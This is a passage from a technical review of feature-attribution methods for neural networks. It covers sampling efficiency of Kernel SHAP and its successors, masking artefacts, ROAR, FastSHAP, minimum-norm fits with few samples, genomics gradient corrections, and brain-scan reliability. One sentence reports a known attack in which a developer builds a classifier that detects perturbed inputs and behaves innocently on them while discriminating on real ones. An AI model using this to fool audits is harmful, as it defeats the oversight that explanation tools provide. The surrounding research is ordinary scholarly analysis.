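| All six possible masked slides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The map in each of the first three rows fits its two masked slides perfectly, but the three maps contradict one another. In two of the five rows, patch C gets a negative score even though the network does not use it.

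More masked images bring the scores closer to the exact values, but slowly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the variance of a modified, unbiased version of Kernel SHAP falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of masked inputs. They found the same pattern in experiments with the original version, for which a proof is difficult. The typical error therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many masked images.

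Because of this regularity, software can estimate how many masked images it will need. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation among the scores is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that standard deviation is still 5% of the gap after 1,000 masked images, reaching 1% will take about $5^2 \times 1{,}000 = 25{,}000$ masked images.

Slack and colleagues give a similar formula for LIME and Kernel SHAP. To determine each importance to within $\pm W$ with 95% confidence, the number of masked images should be about

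$$m \approx \frac{4\, s^2 \times 1.96^2}{\bar{\pi}\, W^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared error of the linear fit and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight of a masked image. With $s^2 = 0.04$ and $\bar{\pi} = 0.5$, a margin of 0.05 takes about 490 masked images, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 12,300.

The number of pieces affects the margin a user needs, although it does not appear in the formula. If 20 superpixels share a score of 1 equally, each gets 0.05, and a margin of 0.01 is narrow enough to detect that. If 196 patches share it equally, each gets about 0.005, so the margin must be about a tenth as wide, which requires about 100 times as many masked images. The increase is smaller when a few patches receive most of the score, as with a compact tumour.

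In their experiments, the number of masked images needed varied widely from one image to another. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the formula gave between 200 and 5,000 at the loosest margin, and up to 20,000 at tighter ones. A fixed setting will therefore waste passes on some images and give unreliable maps for others. For one person in a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME gave contradictory feature importances with 100 and with 2,000 altered inputs.

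Slack and colleagues propose reporting an interval around each score. With 100 altered inputs, their 95% intervals contained the value obtained from 10,000 inputs in 91% to 97% of cases for LIME and 88% to 98% for Kernel SHAP, depending on the data. These intervals cover only sampling error, so a narrow one would not reveal that LIME's fit to the toy slide overshoots the original image's score even when it uses every possible mask.

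They also report that their versions were on average 53% more stable than the originals when the input changed slightly. This gain probably comes from their sampling rule, which picks the masked images whose scores the current fit predicts with the least certainty. The intervals can't explain it, because the new versions produce the same central estimates as the originals when given the same masked images.

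### Getting more from each masked image

The improvement that takes the least computation is to draw masked images in pairs, so that each patch hidden in one is visible in the other. On the toy slide, "A" and "B and C" form one pair, and "B" and "A and C" form another. These four masked slides give the exact values, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas the four unpaired ones in the table gave 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2.

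Covert and Lee tested pairing on four tabular datasets. The original Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, with an average of about 9 times.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing works. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the patches in $S$ visible, and $S^c$ contains all the others, the Shapley values depend only on

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}$$

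Pairing each masked image with its complement cancels whatever the two have in common, so the shared part doesn't disturb the fit. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves a related result, that Kernel SHAP with paired masks gives the same estimates as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features. In the toy network only A and B interact, so the paired fit is exact.

Another improvement is to draw different masks. Kernel SHAP tends to draw masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing. With 196 patches, about 17% of its masked images have just one patch visible or just one hidden. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose the number of visible patches uniformly instead, which reduces that share to 1%. Their method, Leverage SHAP, had about half the error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP software library.

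A number of masked inputs roughly proportional to $d \log d$ is provably enough for a fit almost as good as the one from all $2^d$ subsets. This is far fewer, but a method that treats every pixel as a feature still needs hundreds of thousands of passes through the network. The guarantee is also weaker for networks with strong interactions between features, because it only limits the error relative to that of the best linear fit, which is poor for such networks.

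Recent methods replace the linear fit with a more flexible one based on decision trees, whose Shapley values TreeSHAP can compute exactly without sampling. A leaf of a tree ten levels deep depends on at most ten features, so at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets matter for that leaf, however many features the data have. TreeSHAP can't explain an image network directly. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) instead fit trees to a network's scores on masked inputs, compute the trees' Shapley values, and then correct for the difference between the trees and the network. They report errors up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

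OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, uses trees to find the interactions that matter, then fits only the odd part of the score. Without such a selection, the fit would be unmanageable because 196 patches form over 1.2 million groups of three. The table shows average squared errors for two of their eight tests.

| Estimator | Vision transformer, 16 squares, 1,705 masked images | Crime data, 101 features, 11,126 masked inputs |
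|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| Witter and colleagues' method | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

The two columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. If the $1/m$ rule holds, Leverage SHAP would need almost six times as many masked inputs to match OddSHAP on the crime data. On the image task, OddSHAP did slightly worse than the method from 2025. It also needs more than ten masked inputs per feature to fit any interactions, and with fewer it uses the trees alone.

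*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores so far to choose each new pair of masks. It picks the pair that a statistical model of the network's scores predicts would reduce the uncertainty most. Over 14 test problems, it reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. On the crime data, an earlier method of this kind took 18 hours of extra computation for 2,048 evaluations, while ShapleyOG takes less than a minute.

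ShapleyOG's extra computation saves time overall only when the network is slow. ShapleyOG had the lowest total time when an evaluation took at least a tenth of a second, but OddSHAP was faster at a hundredth. OddSHAP would therefore be the better choice on a processor that classifies 1,000 images per second. A slide network that takes three minutes per pass suits ShapleyOG much better, provided the user divides the slide into about 100 large regions. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a problem with 1,024 features, but they describe very large problems as computationally demanding and leave open whether it keeps its advantage on them.

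None of the image tests in these two papers used more than 16 pieces. Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, and computing those for an image network means running it on every subset of pieces. The methods may well be accurate for 196 patches, but these tests can't confirm it. Shortcuts that work well on trees may also work poorly on deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues tested one that ignores interactions among five or more features. It did very well on most of the tree models but badly on the two deep networks, where such interactions were strong.

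### Masked images unlike anything in training

Better sampling estimates the network's response to masked images more accurately, but that response may be misleading. Grey squares hide evidence, but they also make the image look unusual, and the network may react to that, as it might to a grey rectangle on an X-ray. Kernel SHAP makes the problem worse because, when an image is divided into 196 patches, almost 9% of its masked images show a single patch on a blank background.

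Masking an unimportant area as well gives a rough estimate of how much of the score drop comes from the mask looking unfamiliar to the network. Suppose a slide scores 0.9, and a grey square over a suspicious patch lowers the score to 0.6. If the same square over empty glass lowers it to 0.75, perhaps half of the first drop came from the square itself. The input gradient avoids this problem because it measures the effect of only tiny changes. Integrated Gradients runs the network on dimmed versions of the image, which may also be unfamiliar.

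Filling the hidden patches with material from other images looks more natural than using grey but takes more computation. Averaging over 50 such fillings, the number Fumagalli and colleagues use for tabular data, increases the number of passes for sampled SHAP on 196 patches from 19,600 to 980,000. The fillings may still not match the surrounding tissue.

Masked inputs look unlike real ones, which also lets developers cheat. Slack and others showed in an earlier paper that a developer can build a classifier that recognises altered inputs and behaves harmlessly on them while discriminating on real ones. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP are probably open to the same attack.

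Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, argue that setting a pixel to zero adds a new signal to the image, a sharp dot that cancels the pixel, rather than removing anything. They instead describe the image as a sum of waves and remove whole waves. In their tests, a vision transformer's prediction stayed the same for 80% of photographs when only 8% of the waves were left.

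The argument is weaker than it looks, because removing a wave also amounts to adding its negative. The altered image needs to resemble the training images, and a photograph without its fine waves is merely blurred, which may explain the good results. The method also takes little computation, only a gradient and some Fourier transforms. But every wave extends over the whole picture, so a pathologist can't use a list of important waves to locate the tumour.

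### Removing pixels and training again

Many tests of attribution methods delete the highest-ranked pixels and record how far the network's score falls. The score can also fall because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The test images then resemble the new network's training images, so a sharp fall in accuracy means the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace.

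ROAR tests a new network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose patches A and B are both dark in every tumour slide and light in every healthy one, and the original network uses only A. A faithful map ranks A first. When A is removed, the new network learns to use B and remains just as accurate, so ROAR scores the faithful map poorly.

The removed area can also reveal the class. If a method marks the left side of tumour slides and the right side of healthy ones, the new network can infer the diagnosis from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy then stays high even if the removed pixels held all the original evidence. Liu and colleagues list ROAR among the tests that depend on removing features, and object that many of these tests add new signals. Retraining answers part of that objection, because the new network is trained on images with blank areas, but it also lets the network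 learn what the positions of those areas reveal.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation because it needs an attribution map for every training image. Computing these maps for 100,000 images with sampled SHAP on 196 patches takes almost 2 billion passes, or 23 days at 1,000 passes per second. Comparing four attribution methods at five levels of removal then requires training 20 networks.

### Training a network to produce the scores

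FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves most of the computation from explanation to training. According to Machiraju and colleagues, it trains two extra networks, each about as large as the original classifier. One, a surrogate, learns to imitate the classifier on masked inputs. The other learns to produce the importance scores, so explaining a new image takes a single forward pass.

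Whether FastSHAP saves time depends on how many images need explaining. Training its two networks on 100,000 images for 20 rounds takes as much computation as 12 to 16 million forward passes, even if each image appears with only one mask per round. Sampled SHAP on 196 patches needs 19,600 passes per image, so FastSHAP would take less computation overall after roughly 600 to 800 images. A hospital that explains every scan could reach that number within weeks, but a researcher with only 50 slides would need less computation with sampled SHAP.

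Masked images are also less unfamiliar to the surrogate than to the original classifier, because the surrogate was trained on them. But the scores then describe the surrogate, and they can be wrong about the original classifier where the two differ. Machiraju and colleagues consider training a surrogate often infeasible for very large pretrained models, so they left FastSHAP out of their comparison.

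## A worked model with more input dimensions than samples

The remaining criticism of post-hoc attribution is that it needs a lot of labelled data. In a linear model, we can work out exactly what happens to the attributions when there are far fewer samples than features. We calculated the numbers for this model ourselves; they are not published results.

### The shortest weights that fit

Suppose each label is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $y = w^{*\top}x$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights. The $n$ training inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$. When $n$ is smaller than $d$, there are more weights than labels, so infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly.

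Gradient descent arrives at one of them. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w + t\,X^\top(y - Xw)$$

where $t$ is a small step size and $y - Xw$ holds the current errors. Each step adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so the weights are always a combination $X^\top c$ of the training inputs. They fit the labels when $XX^\top c = y$, which gives

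$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Any other perfect fit equals $\hat w$ plus a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and adding a perpendicular vector makes the weights longer. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm fit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the same argument. Since $y = Xw^*$, we can also write the fit as

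$$\hat w = P w^*, \qquad P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding those inputs. The fit keeps the part of the true weights that lies in this span and loses the rest.

A linear model has two features and one training input, (2, 1). Only the first feature matters, with true weights (1, 0), so the label is 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only move the weights along (2, 1), and it stops at (0.8, 0.4), because 2 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2. The second feature ends up with half the weight of the first, although it has no effect on the label.

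### One true feature among 10,000

Now let all features be independent, with bell-shaped distributions of mean 0 and variance 1. The training inputs then span $n$ random directions out of $d$. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to $n$, and no feature is special, so each entry averages $n/d$. The other entries average zero. On average, therefore, each true weight shrinks to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w_i] = \frac{n}{d}\, w^*_i$$

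Hastie and colleagues show that if the true weights have squared length $r^2$, a fit to $n$ samples with $d$ input dimensions loses $r^2(1 - n/d)$ of that squared length on average.

With 100 samples and 10,000 features, $n/d$ is 0.01. If one feature has a true weight of 1 and the others have 0, the true feature gets a fitted weight of about 0.01. The other 9,999 features get random positive or negative weights of around 0.001. The largest of these is about 0.004, so the true feature still ranks first.

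But the true feature holds only about 1% of the squared weight. Its share of the summed absolute weights, which is what importance mass accuracy measures, is about 0.13%. A heatmap of these weights would show one bright dot, with almost all of the importance spread across the background.

### A hundred true features

Evidence such as a tumour usually covers many pixels. If 100 features share the true weight equally and the true weight vector still has length 1, each feature has a weight of 0.1. Their fitted weights average 0.001, and random variation is also about 0.001.

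Suppose we keep every feature with a fitted weight above 0.001. That includes half of the true features, or 50, because 0.001 is their average. It also includes the false features that are more than one standard deviation above zero, which is about 16% of 9,900, or roughly 1,560. The precision is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 1{,}560} \approx 3\%$$

A random selection would be 1% precise. Raising the cut-off to 0.003 leaves about 15 features, of which only two are true.

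For the true features to stand out clearly, their average weight should exceed the largest false weight. The average is $n/(d\sqrt{k})$ for $k$ equal true features. When $n$ is far below $d$, a false weight has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $d$ such weights is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ standard deviations above zero. The condition is therefore

$$\frac{n}{d\sqrt{k}} > \sqrt{2 \ln d}\;\frac{\sqrt{n}}{d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > 2k \ln d$$

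| $n = 100$, $d = 10{,}000$ | One true feature | 100 equal true features |
|---|---|---|
| True weight of each | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average fitted weight of each | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Typical size of a false weight | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| True features' share of the squared weight | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a true feature outranks a false one (AUROC) | almost 100% | 76% |
| Samples needed for clear separation | about 18 | about 1,840 |

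Precision is only 3% because there are so many false features, even though the AUROC of 0.76 looks respectable beside the scores in the benchmarks with planted shapes.

The rule is rough because it assumes $n$ is tiny compared with $d$, which is no longer true at 1,840 samples. A more exact calculation gives about 1,560. With either number of samples, the typical true feature only draws level with the largest false one. Ranking all 100 true features above all the false ones would take about 3,500 samples by the same reasoning.

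The required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10,000 features to a million raises it from 1,840 to 2,760. Spreading the evidence over twice as many features doubles the required number of samples. Having far fewer samples than input dimensions therefore doesn't by itself make a ranking unreliable, as the example with one true feature shows.

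### Faithful maps of a poor model

The heatmap in this example is faithful to the model, which does use all 10,000 features. But the model has learned the wrong weights, so switching to another attribution method would not recover the true features.

The model also predicts poorly on new samples, where the correlation between its predictions and the true labels is $\sqrt{n/d} = 0.1$. If we use the sign of the prediction to choose between two classes, the model is right about 53% of the time, even though it fits the training data perfectly. Testing the model on new samples would therefore be enough to show that its heatmap shouldn't be trusted.

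A model that predicts poorly can still rank features usefully. With 1,840 samples, the same model would reach only 64% accuracy, but the typical true feature would stand out.

Two teams that each collected 100 samples would get weights with a correlation of about $n/d$, or 0.01. If there were one true feature, both teams would rank it first, but the rest of their maps would have almost nothing in common. Neuroscientists have measured this kind of agreement in real brain data. A team that retrained the model on its own samples, starting from zero weights, would however get exactly the same map each time. Agreement between training runs on the same data is therefore weak evidence that the map is right.

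### Noisy labels and correlated features

Real labels contain errors. If we add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels, a perfect fit has to reproduce the noise as well. By Hastie and colleagues' formula, this adds about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}$$

to the total squared weight, spread over all the features. When the noise is as strong as the signal ($\sigma = 1$), the random variation in each weight rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. For the 100 true features, precision at the 0.001 cut-off falls from 3% to 2%, and clear separation takes twice as many samples, about 3,680.

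Correlated features can make things better or worse. Suppose the 10,000 features form 50 blocks of 200 identical copies, a crude version of neighbouring pixels, and the label equals one of the features. There are only 50 distinct quantities to learn, so 100 samples are plenty. The minimum-norm fit predicts every new label perfectly. It gives each of the 200 copies in the block containing that feature a weight of 1/200, and every other feature a weight of 0.

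The map correctly marks a small area if the copies are neighbouring pixels, but it is scattered if the copies are spread across the input, as connections in different parts of the brain might be. In either case, the model's accuracy can't be used to tell that the weight is spread over 200 features, because any other division of the weight among the copies would predict equally well.

Hastie and colleagues analyse a more realistic version, in which a few hidden variables influence many features. Its prediction error can keep falling as features are added, because each new feature carries some information about the hidden variables. This is one reason a classifier can be accurate with far fewer samples than features, even though the model here, with its independent features, could not be.

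The Haufe transformation doesn't help with the independent model either. Applied to the training data, it gives $X^\top X\hat w/n$, which equals $X^\top y/n$ because the fit is perfect. When $n$ is far below $d$, this is nearly the same as multiplying every fitted weight by $d/n$. That scaling restores the true weights to their proper average size of 0.1, but it also raises the random variation to 0.1, so the ranking hardly changes. The transformation can help when features are correlated, the case Haufe and colleagues designed it for.

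### Sparse fitting

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, describe the minimum-norm fit's loss of weight to false features as signal "bleeding". One remedy is to look for a fit that uses few features. The LASSO does this by penalising the absolute values of the weights:

$$\min_w\; \tfrac12\lVert y - Xw\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

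With a very small penalty $\lambda$ and no label noise, the LASSO picks the weights that fit the training data perfectly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. For the training input (2, 1) with label 2, this sum is 1 for the true weights (1, 0) and 1.2 for the minimum-norm weights (0.8, 0.4). The LASSO therefore recovers the true weights.

The LASSO can also select the wrong feature entirely. If the true weights are (0, 1), the label for the same input is 1. The LASSO then returns (0.5, 0), because these weights sum to 0.5 and the true weights sum to 1. This solution gives the true feature no weight, while the minimum-norm fit, (0.4, 0.2), gives it a weight of 0.2.

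With 100 samples and one true feature among 10,000, the LASSO would almost certainly identify that feature and set the other weights to zero. It can't recover the true weights when there are 100 equal true features, because it minimises the sum of the absolute weights. The true weights sum to 10, while the absolute weights of the minimum-norm fit, which also fits the data perfectly, sum to only about 8.

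Noise and correlation cause different problems for the LASSO. If it has to fit noisy labels exactly, it concentrates the noise in a few features, which harms predictions more than spreading it over many. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that such sparse fits overfit noise, and propose a two-step method that first finds the signal and then spreads the noise over many features. In ordinary use, a larger penalty avoids the problem by leaving some training error. When two features are identical, every division of the weight between them gives the same penalty, so the LASSO's choice is arbitrary. If it selects only one, a clinician could wrongly conclude that the other is irrelevant.

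### Starting weights that training never changes

Neural networks start from random weights instead of zero. In a fully connected first layer, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum $w_j^\top x$ of the inputs. For a training input $x$, the gradient of the error with respect to $w_j$ is some number times $x$. Ordinary gradient descent therefore changes the neuron's weights only within the span of the training inputs, and the part of the starting weights orthogonal to that span does not change.

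In the two-feature example, suppose the weights start at (0.5, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input (2, 1). Training adds (0.8, 0.4), giving (1.3, −0.6). The model still fits the label perfectly, since 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, but the irrelevant second feature now has a substantial negative weight that comes from the random start.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the unchanged directions a "frozen subspace". In the linear models they analyse, the initial weights in those directions never change during training and can raise the error on new data.

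Practitioners commonly draw starting weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.01 for the 10,000 features here. Training on 100 samples changes the weights in only 100 of the 10,000 directions, so almost all of this randomness remains. A single true feature, which ranked first when training started from zero, now gets an average weight of 0.01, with random variation of 0.01. On average, about 2,400 false features would outrank it.

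Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for a nonlinear network. They study a network with one hidden layer, train only the first-layer weights, and assume that the training inputs leave $\ell$ of the $d$ directions empty. Let $a$ be the share of hidden neurons that are active for a given input from the occupied directions, and $g_\perp$ the part of the input gradient that points in the empty ones. With standard starting weights, it is very likely that

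$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2d}} \;\le\; \lVert g_\perp\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2a\,\ell}{d}}$$

With 100 training inputs, 10,000 features and half the neurons active, this part of the gradient has a length between about 0.5 and 1. For comparison, the weights the linear model learns from the same number of samples have a total length of 0.1.

Such a gradient is faithful to the network, because a small step in the empty directions can change the prediction. Melamed and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions, in a study of adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. The gradient is misleading only if someone reads it as evidence of what the network learned from the data.

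If new inputs also have no component in those directions, the random weights don't affect predictions, so the network can be accurate and still have a noisy gradient. If the directions are empty only because there were too few training samples, new inputs will vary in them and the network will be less accurate.

### Removing the leftover randomness

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, gradually removes the untrained part. Melamed and colleagues show that after $T$ steps, with learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the remaining fraction is

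$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, 99% remains after 1,000 steps, and reaching 1% takes about 460,000 steps. A small dataset makes this worse, because one pass through 100 samples in batches of ten is only ten steps. Simply turning on weight decay may therefore achieve very little.

Starting with smaller weights works immediately. In the linear model, dividing the starting weights by 100 reduces their random contribution to 0.0001 per feature, well below the 0.001 caused by having too few samples. Advani and Saxe also recommend small starting weights, to improve accuracy. *Minnorm training* (2018) proposes an algorithm that removes the untrained part of the weights. In a test on three-layer linear networks with 150 examples, the algorithm eventually matched the performance of a linear model from which the researchers had removed that part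 by hand, regardless of the starting scale.

Noise in the inputs can also help. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) finds that training can control the weights along otherwise empty directions if the data contain some noise in those directions and there are enough samples. In linear networks, though, those weights shrink only slowly.

At best, these remedies bring a linear model closer to the minimum-norm fit, which is still only 3% precise with 100 equal true features and 100 samples. Averaging the attribution maps of many networks with different random starts has the same limit, because all the networks were trained on the same samples.

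The result about untrained directions also doesn't carry over directly to most image classifiers. A convolutional filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and a single photograph supplies tens of thousands of patches to train it on, so a first layer made of such filters will rarely have untrained directions. The popular optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so its steps can leave the span of the training inputs. The argument applies best to fully connected networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on long lists of measurements, such as gene activity or brain connections.

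### Gradient noise in DNA sequences

Even with plenty of samples, the encoding of the data can leave a direction in which the data don't vary. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found an example in networks that read DNA. Software usually represents each position in a sequence by four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add to 1.

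No real sequence can show a network what happens when that sum changes. Take any network and add to its output

$$c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

for one position. The expression in brackets is 0 for every real sequence, so all predictions stay the same, but all four gradients at that position rise by $c$. Training on real sequences can't determine $c$, and its final value depends partly on the random starting weights.

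Majdandzic and colleagues remove this component by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position. For example, gradients of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.5, so they become 0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. The subtraction doesn't change the differences between the letters' gradients, which give a first approximation of how a mutation would affect the prediction.

They tested the correction on artificial sequences of 200 letters with short patterns planted at known positions. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the known answer for several network designs, each trained from 50 random starts. It helped Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as well as the plain input gradient. Larger starting weights made the unsupported component larger, as expected if that component came from the random start.

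In one of the convolutional networks, the gradient at about 5% to 15% of positions pointed more than 60 degrees away from the directions in which the data can vary. At 60 degrees, three quarters of the gradient's squared length lies outside those directions. Many of these positions had low scores, so correcting the gradient there made little visible difference.

This noise cannot be due to too little data, because the networks had 14,000 training sequences for 800 input numbers, and more sequences would leave the same directions empty. Majdandzic and colleagues also point out that methods that replace one letter with another and rerun the network don't need the correction, because every altered sequence is still valid.

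A similar correction for scarce samples would project the gradient onto the span of the training inputs. In the linear model, this would recover the minimum-norm weights. But it would also hide weights that affect predictions for new inputs, so the map would be less faithful. The DNA correction doesn't have this drawback, because no real sequence varies in the direction it removes.

### Speech classifiers trained with different seeds

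Retraining can change a network's attributions without changing its accuracy, as it did for the electrocardiogram networks. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) blame standard training, which rewards only prediction. They are promoting their own language model, which is designed to be interpretable. Too little data is not enough to explain why accurate models have different attributions, because two linear models with independent features must have identical weights if they make identical predictions on all new inputs. The attributions may differ because the inputs contain duplicate information, or because the models choose the same class while computing different scores.

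Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, measured how much attributions change when the same network is trained again. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech network pretrained on a large collection of recordings, with nine random seeds on three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, which of 40 people is speaking, and the intent of a spoken command. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine versions almost always gave the same answer.

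For each pair of versions, Shen and colleagues compared the 20% of the input with the highest scores. Two random maps would share 20% of those features. The researchers tested four methods (the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and a form of occlusion) on the raw sound wave, on its frequencies over time, and on the output of the network's first layers.

Most combinations of method and input had a typical overlap below 60%. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. LIME was often barely above chance, though part of its inconsistency may come from its random masks, which can change the scores even for a single network. Adding up the scores over 20-millisecond frames or whole words didn't help.

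Covering whole words from the start worked much better, but only for recognising intent. A command to turn on the lights depends on a few particular words, so the versions of the network have few others to rely on. The overlap was lower for the part of the command that names a location, which Shen and colleagues think may reflect redundant words. A speaker's voice is present throughout the recording, so each version may rely on different moments.

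The gender and speaker tasks had about 9,600 training recordings, fewer than the 48,000 measurements in three seconds of sound sampled 16,000 times per second. But neighbouring measurements are highly correlated, and pretraining had already taught the network a great deal about speech. Shen and colleagues never varied the number of training recordings, so their results don't show whether more data would have improved the overlap. Testing this would require training the network on, say, 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 recordings and comparing the maps.

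High agreement between seeds wouldn't have shown that there was enough data either, since all nine versions learned from the same recordings.

### Tree-based and linear models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP scores across five models trained on the same data. Four are based on decision trees and one is a linear model, logistic regression. All five were trained on each of 24 tabular datasets, which cover subjects such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. The comparison includes only cases that all five models put in the same class.

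In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. Among defendants whom XGBoost (a tree-based model) and logistic regression both rated as likely to reoffend, prior convictions had the most importance in XGBoost, while age had the most in logistic regression.

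Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove the gap. If the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, a tree can represent that interaction but a linear model can't, however many samples it has. The two models may still put a particular person in the same class. This is a convincing reason for some disagreement to persist, so disagreement between different types of model is not good evidence that there are too few samples.

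A further experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training as the cause. XGBoost models trained on the same samples with different seeds agreed perfectly, whereas XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. The perfect agreement is weak evidence, because XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so changing the seed doesn't change the model. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55. Thackshanaramana attributes this to randomness in their training and acknowledges that the theory doesn't account for it.

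All 24 datasets have more samples than features, so the study doesn't test the situation in the worked model. The closest case is a dataset of 1,080 short documents with 856 word features, and the study used 864 of the documents (80%) for training. In that dataset, 61.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5, compared with 12.3% for a dataset of 1,372 banknotes with four features.

Thackshanaramana explains the difference by the number of interactions between features. But the document dataset also has far fewer samples per feature, and the study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. The SHAP calculation may also have contributed. For logistic regression, Thackshanaramana used Kernel SHAP with 1,000 masked inputs per explanation, barely more than the minimum of 857 needed to determine scores for 856 features. Averaged over the datasets, this sampling error was small compared with the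 differences between models, but it may not have been small for the dataset with the most features.

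## Brain scans and the connections that predict behaviour

Brain-imaging studies often have proportions like those of the worked model, with a few hundred people and tens of thousands of features. In a resting-state fMRI scan, a person lies still while the scanner records slow changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Researchers divide the brain into regions, average the signal within each one, and calculate how closely each pair of regions rises and falls together. Neuroscientists call that correlation a functional connection. With 419 regions, the correlations fill a 419 by 419 table whose two halves mirror each other, so the number of distinct features per person is

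$$\frac{419 \times 418}{2} = 87{,}571$$

A model learns to predict a trait, such as a vocabulary test score, from these features. Researchers then often interpret the connections most important to the prediction as the circuits behind the ability. Most studies of this kind have fewer than a few hundred participants, according to *Multilayer meta-matching* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers can't build a known vocabulary circuit into a living brain, so these studies have no ground truth against which to check importance scores. They can still check whether data from two separate groups of people produce the same scores.

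### Agreement between two halves of a dataset

To measure split-half reliability, researchers divide the participants into two groups, train a model on each, and compare the two lists of scores. Let $f_{1,k}$ and $f_{2,k}$ be the scores of connection $k$ in the two halves, $K$ the number of connections, and $\bar f$ and $s^2$ the mean and variance of all the scores pooled together. The intraclass correlation is

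$$\text{ICC} = \frac{1}{K s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (f_{1,k}-\bar f)(f_{2,k}-\bar f)$$

Suppose four connections score 2, 1, −1 and −2 in one half and 1, 2, −2 and −1 in the other. The products of the paired scores add up to 8 and the pooled variance is 2.5, so the ICC is 8/(4 × 2.5) = 0.8. The ICC is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Readers of a brain map usually look at the strongest connections. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, we can calculate what share of the connections in the top tenth of one half would also be in the top tenth of the other. This share would be 10% by chance, 13% with an ICC of 0.08, 19% with an ICC of 0.25, and 51% with an ICC of 0.75.

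### Two hundred people in each half

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, made this comparison with scans from the Human Connectome Project, a study of healthy young adults. Each person was scanned for about an hour, and an atlas of 376 regions gave 70,500 connections. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, and predicted three cognitive measures and, for comparison, sex.

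They used several linear models, including the LASSO and ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar scans, and its result can be converted into one weight per connection. The table shows averages over 100 splits. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Crystallised intelligence is a score on a vocabulary test.

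| Model | Accuracy | ICC of weights | ICC after Haufe transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
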